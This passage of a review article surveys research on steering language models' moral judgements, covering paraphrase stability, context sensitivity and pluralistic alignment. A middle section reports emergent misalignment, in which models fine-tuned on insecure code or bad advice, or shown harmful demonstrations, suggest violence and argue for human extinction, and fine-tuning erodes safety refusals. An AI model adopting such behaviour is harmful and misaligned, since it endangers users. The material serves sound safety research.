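Most of the unstable verdicts were in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped more than twice as often as verdicts that blamed one side. In one such story, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the narrator ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three models switched to blaming him. Four reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer, still flipped 19.4 per cent of verdicts when the instructions or answer format changed.

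*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that must take or decline an action. In one scenario, the agent can stop a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five complete paraphrases of each scenario and ran each one 100 times at every level of severity. Eight of the nine models had at least one scenario in which two paraphrases of the same situation led to rates of action more than 50 percentage points apart. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

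These gaps are worst cases from only three scenarios, each designed so that either choice was defensible, so they don't necessarily contradict the flip rate of 7.5 per cent. The paraphrases also rewrote the whole text, whereas the surface edits on Reddit posts changed a sentence or a detail. The two studies suggest that small edits rarely change a model's answer, but that completely rewriting a close case can have a very large effect. A developer who tests a steered model on only one version of each dilemma can't tell how much its answers depend on the wording.

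### New languages

There is less evidence on languages. The clearest example is GPT-5-mini, which was told to put honesty before justice and did so far less often in Hindi than in English. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mention earlier findings that translation can change or even reverse a moral verdict, but they did not test this themselves.

Whether a model should give the same answer in every language depends on the aim. A model that follows a stated stance should. If the aim is to predict what people would say, the language is a clue to which people are meant. A question in Hindi probably comes from someone in India, where people may judge the case differently from people in Ohio. If the prompt named the relevant group, the model would not have to guess it from the language.

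Some failures may also come from the machine translation, because a badly translated option could make a model seem to ignore its stance. It would help to have a fluent speaker check the dilemmas where the answers differ between the two languages.

### Changes that should matter

A well-steered model should still change its answer in response to some facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) introduces Contextual MoralChoice, a dataset for studying how models respond to such facts. It builds on the high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice, in which someone has a reason to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

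GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each scenario. A consequentialist variant spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, an emotional one describes the victims' suffering vividly, and a relational one replaces strangers with someone close, so that the hostages become "your family". After a manual review, the dataset had 302 scenarios and 585 variants. The researchers measured the shift in a model's preference as

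$$\text{CPS}^{(v)}(x) = p(a^* \mid v(x)) - p(a^* \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the original scenario, $v(x)$ is the variant and $a^*$ is the action that breaks the rule. They estimated each probability from 60 answers, using the same question forms as the original MoralChoice survey.

Of the 22 models tested, 19 mostly kept to the rule in the original scenarios. Nearly all became more willing to break it in the variants, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect. How strictly a model kept to the rule at first did not predict how much its answers changed. Answers from newer OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to change less than those from their predecessors. The newest models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

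Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted in the same direction, but the largest shift was for relationships (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). How often a model agreed with people on the original scenarios did not reliably predict how closely its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o-mini matched people's overall preference in 65 per cent of the original scenarios, and a small model called OpenHermes did so in only 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes' shifts correlated better with people's for explicit benefits (0.52 against 0.40) and emotion (0.61 against 0.50).

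The survey is too small to support detailed conclusions. Each participant saw one version of each scenario, so each version received about 33 answers, and the margin of error for a single scenario's shift is larger than the average shift. With 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. The participants were mostly young and European. The survey shows that people respond to all three kinds of variant, but their order is less certain.

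Whether a model should change its answer depends on which facts its moral stance makes relevant, so a developer has to decide which facts those are before running this test. The consequentialist and emotional variants mostly draw attention to facts already in the story, so a large shift by a model with a fixed ranking of values looks more like a failed paraphrase test than good judgement. The relational variant adds a new fact. A stance that treats everyone's welfare impartially would still require the same answer, but one that puts loyalty to family first might not.

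Developers can also adjust the sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer did this in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a vector to the model's internal state as it answered. The vector could increase or reduce all three kinds of shift, but it lowered scores on other tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. Telling the model in the system prompt to disregard the extra context reduced the consequentialist shift even further, but was less effective for the other two. They tested only one small model on 32 scenarios, so the results may not hold more widely.

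The agent scenarios in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* show that a model can give stable answers without changing them when it should, and the reverse. In one scenario, the model decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. As the price rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of recommending it fell from 96 to 2 per cent, which seems reasonable. In another, the same model consistently told a customer how a financial service handles personal data instead of providing a link to the policy, even after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked for the link. In that scenario, GPT-5.4 handled the cases with a clear resolution perfectly but gave unstable answers when the right choice was open.

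### Advice that doesn't apply

A steered model also has to recognise when a moral instruction is irrelevant. *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) studied this with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that answered questions by picking out words from a short text. In one text, an atheist man gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and the question is who crossed the border illegally. Nothing in the text supports either answer, so a preference for one man reveals a stereotype.

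The researchers then added a sentence of advice. Ethical advice, such as not judging people by their religion, should remove the preference. Advice to discriminate should strengthen it, and advice about gender should make no difference to a question about religion. If the text identified who had used a fake passport, the model should name that person.

Without further training, RoBERTa barely responded to the advice. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about religion taught it to follow advice on religion, including in questions it had not seen. Some of this carried over to ethnicity but almost none to gender. The model apparently learned to follow ethical advice better than it learned to recognize when the advice applied. It struggled to disregard irrelevant advice, and on gender questions where the text gave the answer, it often failed to choose the right person.

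GPT-4 could apply most of the policies that Rao and colleagues put in its prompt, so the finding that untrained models ignore ethical advice is out of date. But those policies were written for the dilemmas they accompanied, so the result doesn't show whether a newer model would disregard an irrelevant one. A simple check is to add irrelevant policies and see whether the answers change.

### When narrow training spreads

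In Ethical-Advice Taker, the lesson hardly spread beyond its subject, but training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model behave worse on many other subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for human extinction.

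The apparent purpose of the examples seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, and most of the wider effect disappeared. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o using incorrect advice in several fields instead of code, and the advice had a stronger effect than the insecure code. Subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, had slightly more effect than obvious ones.

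Fine-tuning on bad advice about one topic can also worsen a model's advice on ordinary moral questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers to some questions about everyday relationships, although less often than to questions about safety and harm.

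Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes the effect to a "persona" already present in the model. It identifies a small set of internal directions linked to broad misalignment, and blocking them during training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a switch to an evil persona can't explain the pattern they found. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, answers became less harmful the further a question was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The average rank correlation was −0.73, but they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so the relationship for individual questions is probably weaker.

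The two accounts may be compatible, since training could strengthen a persona that appears most on questions similar to the training data. The pattern with distance also resembles what we would expect from the formula for $K(q', q)$, which is a larger effect on questions that the model represents much like the training questions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance.

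Mixing good examples into the training data is a less reliable remedy. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mixture of bad security advice and good answers seemed fine on the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the questions asked for an explanation suitable for a beginner, a context related to the training data. A test on unrelated topics can therefore miss a problem that appears only when the questions are phrased like the training examples.

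These experiments used flawed code and bad advice, which few people would regard as sincere moral positions, so they don't show that fine-tuning on one side of a contested moral question would make a model malicious. They are still a reason to test a morally fine-tuned model on subjects far from those it was trained on. Wider effects can also be good, as when Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in very different situations after training on ethical advice.

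### Can examples in the prompt do the same?

Demonstrations can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the same bad advice either as eight answers the assistant appeared to have given or as documents for it to consult. They then asked it questions on other subjects and had a second model and human raters check its answers.

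The examples caused widespread misalignment when they appeared as answers but hardly any when they appeared as documents. The table shows these results alongside those from fine-tuning. It includes *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which trained models on three kinds of bad advice, and *Position* (2026), which trained them on harmless but odd preferences.

| Study | What the model received | Result on other questions |
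|---|---|---|
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice | 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% misaligned |
| *Position* | Fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences | 4.5% to 5.9% misaligned |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight demonstrations of bad financial or sports advice | 28.6% and 31.4% misaligned |
| Liu and colleagues | The same advice as documents | 1.1% and 1.4% misaligned |
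| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Average "evil" score of 27.7 out of 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Eight openly evil demonstrations | Average "evil" score of 17.5 out of 100 |

The rates for demonstrations and for fine-tuning on bad advice are very similar, but they come from different models and different questions, so this may be a coincidence. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways. Low rates like those in *Position* are especially hard to interpret without the rate for the same model before training.

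Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning and demonstrations more directly, using the same four open models and the same questions. Fine-tuning had the larger effect, even though the demonstrations were openly evil and the training data were only insecure code. Unlike the effect of fine-tuning, the effect of demonstrations didn't fade on questions further from the examples. This fits the idea that demonstrations change what the model infers about who is answering, which would affect its answers to every question in the conversation.

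Susceptibility varies a great deal between models. In Grok 4.1, presenting bad financial advice as demonstrations instead of documents raised the misalignment rate by only 10.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also screened other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and report that several showed no difference. A few demonstrations may therefore cause broad misalignment in a current model, but the rate can't be assumed without testing that model.

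The comparison with documents may also be useful for ordinary moral steering. If it holds for harmless content, developers should supply a norm as reference text when they want a model to know it without adopting its source's style and attitude. Demonstrations would suit cases where they want the model to answer in the same manner throughout.

### How long the changes last

In a long conversation, the software may drop or summarise the oldest text, including any demonstrations. Even if the demonstrations stay, later messages also influence the answer. In the toy calculation with strict and lenient answerers, adding three strict answers after two lenient demonstrations would lower the chance of a lenient answer from 0.72 to about 0.26.

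Real models may not weigh the conversation this way, and there is little direct evidence about moral demonstrations over many turns. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that models don't always follow the pattern of earlier answers. A record of bad answers had little effect on the Gemini model unless the prompt also presented them as behaviour to continue. Most of the other experiments on moral prompts asked each question in a fresh conversation, so their scores describe first replies better than later ones. Developers can repeat the stance or the demonstrations with each request, but they should also test the model late in a conversation, after a user has argued with it.

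Later training can weaken what a model learned from fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which further fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A small amount of data was enough, even when the data was harmless, and the effect also occurred with LoRA. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) likewise lists the erosion of safety training among the unexpected effects of fine-tuning. The 2023 and 2024 experiments used older models and measured refusals, so they don't show how quickly a taught moral verdict would fade. The closest evidence on verdicts is even older. When Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on international surveys, its scores matched English speakers' moral ratings less well than before.

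Unwanted learned behavior can be harder to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the relevant directions during bad training prevented the model's tendency to misbehave, but editing the weights afterward didn't remove it. Developers therefore can't assume that later training will preserve the values they taught or remove the ones they didn't intend. The safest course is to keep the original weights and rerun all four tests after each round of training.

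## What can these methods do when people disagree about the answer?

Testing whether a change carries over is useful only if the developer knows which answer the model should give. People disagree about that on contested questions, and the usual ways of preparing training data and reading off the model's answers can remove all sign of the disagreement.

### How a 60-40 split disappears

Suppose that 100 people read the homework dilemma and 60 of them call it acceptable for the teenager to keep the secret (the figures are invented). A developer could train a model on all 100 votes. If $p$ is the model's probability of answering "acceptable", the average loss per vote is

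$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$$

If 60% of the votes are "acceptable" and the model gives that answer probability $p$, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Training on an "acceptable" vote raises the answer's log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, and training on an "unacceptable" vote lowers them in proportion to $p$. The average change is proportional to $0.6(1-p) - 0.4p = 0.6 - p$, which is zero when the model's probability matches the share of "acceptable" votes.

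Developers often keep only the majority label, so the 40 dissenting votes have no effect on training. The loss is then $-\ln p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. A model trained to $p = 0.99$ would have an average loss of about 1.85 on the original votes, compared with 0.67 for the model at $p = 0.6$.

Users may never notice this difference. Software that always picks the most likely answer will output "acceptable" every time with either model. If the software instead draws answers at random, about 60 in 100 users of the model trained on every vote will get the answer that keeping the secret is acceptable, and 40 will get the answer that it isn't. This preserves the split across users, but each user sees only one verdict and doesn't know that others got the opposite one.

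A probability of 0.6 could mean that people are divided, or that nearly everyone agrees but the model's prediction of their answer is uncertain.

### What a 3-to-2 mix of examples conveys

If a prompt contains demonstrations about five different dilemmas, three answered "acceptable" and two "unacceptable", the obvious reading is that three of the acts are acceptable and two aren't. One person with consistent views could have given all five answers, so the prompt doesn't show that people disagree.

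In the toy calculation with strict and lenient answerers, three lenient answers and two strict ones make the chance of another lenient answer 0.58, which is close to the observed proportion of 0.6 only by coincidence. With 30 lenient and 20 strict answers, the chance rises to almost 0.80, because the calculation estimates which kind of answerer is responding rather than copying the proportion of lenient answers. The chance would settle near 0.6 only if the calculation also included an answerer who gives the lenient answer 60 per cent of the time.

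Real models may still copy the proportion of answers in their prompts. *BiasICL* (2025) found that models interpreting medical images gave positive diagnoses more often as the share of positive demonstrations rose, in a nearly linear relationship. If moral prompts work the same way, a 3-to-2 mix in favor of "acceptable" would make that answer more likely for every question, including clear-cut ones.

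A developer can also show disagreement in the label of a single example. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, offensive language and abuse. It labelled each example with the majority verdict, a list of votes such as [0,0,1,1,0] (a 3 to 2 split), or proportions such as [0.7, 0.3]. But even with demonstrations in the prompt, the four small models tested often failed to capture the full range of judgements.

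Predicting each person's answers separately seems to work better. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the spread of labels for a text or the label that a particular annotator chose. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that prompting could predict individual annotators' labels, and that combining these predictions gave a competitive estimate of the spread. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a similar approach and reports that including each annotator's earlier ratings in the prompt was crucial. The model then has to identify only one annotator per prompt. None of these studies used moral dilemmas, and the approach needs several past answers from every person.

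### Why one blank is not enough

A cloze prompt can represent the proportion of people who give each answer. If a model completing "Keeping a sibling's secret from your parents is ___" gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" a probability of 0.4, the moral score is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

A one-word answer can't give people's reasons. Some of the 60 people may think that trust between siblings comes first, and others only that the problem is still small enough to fix without the parents. Some of the 40 might change their minds if the sibling's grades weren't slipping. A model could fill the blank with "debatable", but that wouldn't explain what the debate is about. Model editing has the same limit, since an edit can make "right", "wrong" or "debatable" the top word, but none of these words explains the disagreement.

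### What could a model aim for instead?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives to a single averaged preference. A model could present the range of reasonable views, follow a chosen stance, or match a population's spread of answers.

**Presenting the range of views.** They call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A response meets the target if it includes every reasonable answer. In the homework case, it would give the reasons for telling the parents and for keeping quiet.

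Presenting the range of reasonable answers suits people who want advice, because they can weigh the reasons themselves. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this affects users' judgements. Deciding which answers count as reasonable is difficult. A threshold of 10 per cent support would include both sides of a 60-40 split but exclude a view held by 9 per cent of people, even though they may have a good argument. With a very low threshold, the model may present a fringe opinion as a serious rival to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but Sorensen and colleagues note that models struggled to do this.

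The target also requires long answers, so it doesn't suit a cloze prompt or a system that has to act. Both prompting and training can teach the format. AiSocrates relied on demonstrations and principles, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views.

**Following a chosen stance.** A model can apply a stance that the user or developer specifies, such as putting honesty before autonomy. This makes the model useful to people who don't share its default values. With value-stance training, even small models can learn to do this in simple dilemmas. But someone has to decide which stances to allow. A stance that names a group, such as "answer as a Hindu", can also lead to stereotyped answers, and members of the group may disagree among themselves.

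*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking whether a model follows a stance faithfully is harder than checking whether its answer changes. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed an organisation's way of making decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they did this were about equally accurate in their final answers, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

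In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to express particular values at particular strengths. The models followed some requests better than others, and when a prompt combined several values, a strong one tended to dominate. The results were also hard to measure, because models that rated how far a text supported or opposed a value disagreed about which it did 48 per cent of the time. Having the models rank texts against each other only reduced this to 29 per cent.

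**Matching a population's spread.** For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a group $g$, the aim is

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the model's probability and $P_H$ is the share of people in the group who give that answer. This is the natural target for testing a survey before running it or for studying public opinion, since it keeps minority views in proportion. It makes less sense for advice, because a teenager gains nothing from receiving one of two verdicts at random. A model that matches a population will also repeat its common prejudices at the rate people express them. And the target describes opinion at one time, so Talat and colleagues' objection to treating averaged judgements as moral verdicts still applies.

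$P_H$ is only an estimate. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen people call an act acceptable, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a model that outputs 0.52 could be as close to the true share as one that outputs 0.6.

A model could also decline to give a verdict. One argument for this is that a widely used assistant could sway many people in the same direction on a question they have good reason to settle for themselves. But the user asked for help, and a refusal may leave them with less to go on than a friend's opinion would. The developer must still decide which questions are contested, because declining to say whether slavery was wrong would treat a settled question as an open one. A model that acts on someone's behalf can't always stay neutral, since doing nothing has consequences too. Declining is most defensible when the model withholds only the verdict and still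 explains the considerations.

In the MoralChoice survey, some commercial models at first refused to answer a small set of scenarios, but Scherrer and colleagues found that a simple instruction was enough to get answers. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular format, they recorded a probability of 0.5. The results therefore don't distinguish a model that refused from one that chose each option half the time.

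### Do ordinary models preserve disagreement?

Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 high-ambiguity scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten moral rules. They used a language model to expand these to 2,000, then reviewed the results and cut them down. Seven of the 28 models had clear preferences on the final set, with an average uncertainty equivalent to an 80-20 split.

GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude also tended to agree with each other, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two of them. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the terminally ill mother die, and continuing a revolution that would cost lives but could free many people.

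Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models their shared views. Their survey can't confirm this, because the models with clear preferences were also mostly the largest in their families. They compared the models with each other, not with a measured spread of human opinion, so the results can't show on which scenarios an 80-20 split was too confident. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the result is mainly useful as an early warning.

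Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of base models and their tuned versions with those of survey respondents, using a distance that is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose after tuning from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma and from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. Even the base models were a poor match, since the distance between US and Japanese respondents was only 0.26. The researchers hypothesize that tuning increases the distance because pretraining rewards a model for producing answers as often as they occur in its data, while later training does not.

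The clearest evidence on moral questions comes from Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, with about 32 human judgements for each. To reduce the chance that models would rely on memorised posts, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They asked ten models for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given.

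The models matched people well when people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" answers differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split 50-50, a model with that error would split 84-16, usually in favour of "acceptable". The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values in their reasons, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent for the models and 5.5 per cent for people.

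### Can prompting bring it back?

Telling the models to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't help. Russo and colleagues had more success with value profiles. For each answer, their method draws a set of values that people often mention on that topic and tells the model to reason from them. One answer might start from honesty and loyalty, and the next from care and independence. This improved the match with people's answers by 64.3 per cent. The profiles come from the forum's users, so the method reproduces their range of values and may work less well for other groups.

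A model may also contain more information about the split than its answers show. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well five models could predict the way groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions. Some prompts only named the group, while others added five similar questions with the group's actual spread of answers. The models gave their predictions in several ways. In the table, a score of 0 means the prediction matched the group's answers perfectly, and 1 means it didn't match at all.

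| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states the percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4 writes out 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Every option equally likely | 0.363 |
| GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters | 0.550 |
| Everyone gives the majority answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4 could describe the split fairly well, but its answer probabilities were less accurate than treating every option as equally likely. Similarly, when the researchers told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip, the models could state the right proportion, but their probabilities for "heads" and "tails" didn't match it. At least for models of that generation, asking for percentages is therefore a better way to find out how people divide on a moral question than reading the model's next-word probabilities.

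### Can fine-tuning?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. Their data came from Scruples, which contains 10,000 pairs of actions (the Dilemmas) and 32,000 Reddit stories (the Anecdotes). For each pair, annotators chose the less ethical action. For each story, the researchers reduced the forum's votes to "right" or "wrong".

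The table shows two losses before and after training, and lower is better for both. Cross-entropy is the loss from the 60-40 calculation, and the Dirichlet loss also allows for the votes being only a sample.

| Data | Model | Cross-entropy | Dirichlet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Zephyr 7B | 0.732 → 0.699 | 4.70 → 3.33 |
| Dilemmas | Mistral 7B | 0.709 → 0.700 | 4.51 → 3.21 |
| Dilemmas | Llama 3 8B | 0.743 → 0.684 | 3.45 → 3.29 |
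| Anecdotes | Zephyr 7B | 0.697 → 0.650 | 12.94 → 8.94 |
| Anecdotes | Mistral 7B | 0.670 → 0.665 | 12.50 → 8.54 |
| Anecdotes | Llama 3 8B | 0.853 → 0.601 | 10.89 → 8.23 |

Every score improved, and Senthilkumar and colleagues call the gains significant. But on the Dilemmas, two of the three tuned models still had slightly worse cross-entropy than a model that always gave both answers a probability of 0.5, which would score about 0.693. BERT and RoBERTa models from the original Scruples project did better than all three, though there may not have been much room to improve, since even a perfect prediction of a 60-40 split scores 0.673. The tuned models probably learned to be less overconfident, but it is less clear that they learned which cases divide people.

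*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives better evidence on this, though from US opinion polls instead of moral dilemmas. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the full spread of answers to poll questions, holding out 15 per cent of the 1,506 questions for testing. Jo measured error by Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two answers are, so confusing "a top priority" with "important" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "should not be done". The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the unseen questions afterwards.

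Jo also tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's answers more or less certain by the same factor without teaching it anything about particular questions. This alone reduced the distance to 0.17. Adjusting the model's confidence could therefore account for more than half of the improvement, and the rest suggests that training taught the model something about how opinion divides.

In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on the others. The match improved for nearly every pair of topics. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, and Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are connected. The broad improvement could also come from the model learning to spread its answers out on any topic.

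After training on the polls, the model was less certain and less accurate on most of the general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports, where each question has one correct answer. This may be because it had learned to divide its probability among several answers. Such training might also make a model less firm on clear-cut moral questions, so a developer should test those as well as contested ones.

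Open-ended answers were harder. Jo trained the same model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where people are asked, for example, to name something they read besides books. The average mismatch on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also began to cut its stories short and tell jokes without punchlines. Moral advice is open-ended too, so the success with multiple-choice polls may not carry over to it.

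### Wrong answers and missing agreement

One pair in Scruples compares posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for not trusting you about where you were. Four-fifths of the annotators thought the anger was less ethical, but before fine-tuning, Mistral gave a probability of about 95 per cent that the piano post was. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports that 11 of the 28 models tested on MoralChoice chose to fake a foul in a basketball game, although annotators clearly preferred playing fairly. People largely agree about these cases, so better data or a better method could fix the models' failure to give the agreed answer.

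Suppose a developer trains a model to tell the teenager to keep the secret, and it does so in every wording and language. The training has worked, but 40 people in 100 still object. More demonstrations or a more precise edit would not satisfy them, because they disagree with the answer the developer chose.

It helps to write down a model's target before measuring anything. The method needs work if the model misses the target, but people who object to a model that meets it are objecting to the target itself. The gap of 0.34 that Russo and colleagues found is a failure for a model meant to reproduce the forum's opinions, but we can learn much less from it about a model meant to explain both sides.

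### Who chooses the answers, and by what right?

In every steering experiment, somebody chose the target. The PALMS researchers acknowledged that they wrote their positions from a US perspective. Delphi's makers picked the datasets, and crowdworkers supplied the judgements. Taking the majority label or selecting a population for the model to match is also a choice about whose views count. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against giving everyone a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences.

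The best argument for letting developers decide is accountability. If a company publishes the values it trains for, outsiders can read them, test the model against them and know whom to blame. A written policy can also protect an unpopular minority when a vote would not. But publishing a policy doesn't give anyone else a say in it, and a company's staff have no special authority on questions such as assisted dying. Users who dislike one company's values can choose another's model, but given the agreement among the four commercial models in 2023, switching between them would often have led to the same verdict.

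Public input would give a say to the people who live with the results. Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury whose members each score possible answers, and a formula that combines the scores $j_1, \dots, j_n$ into one overall score $w$, for any $\alpha$ other than 1:

$$w^{1-\alpha} = \frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, $w$ is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors give a plain "acceptable" a score of 1 and the other 40 give it 0.1, while all 100 give a balanced answer 0.6. The plain "acceptable" wins on the average, by 0.64 to 0.60, but the balanced answer wins by 0.6 to 0.1 if only the lowest score counts.

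The same jury can therefore support either answer, and someone has to choose both the jurors and $\alpha$. The formula also assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful. Supporters of public input can fairly reply that these choices are at least visible, so people can argue about them, whereas people who use majority labelling make similar choices without stating them.

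Letting users choose which values a model applies avoids the need for one answer. A person who puts honesty first and a person who puts loyalty first can each get advice that fits their values. This is attractive for decisions that mostly affect the person asking, but less so when others bear the consequences. In the homework case, the sibling is affected but has no say in the teenager's settings. Some users also ask for advice because they haven't decided which value matters more, and a model that only applies their stated stance can't help them decide. Developers can limit the stances on offer, but then they have to settle who decides which ones to allow.

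A reasonable arrangement would combine all three. Public input could set the limits, users could choose a stance within them, and developers could publish the default and take responsibility for it. The default deserves the most scrutiny because many users will probably never change it. On contested questions, describing the range of reasonable views seems a better default than giving a verdict, because it leaves users free to decide and shows them that others have decided differently.
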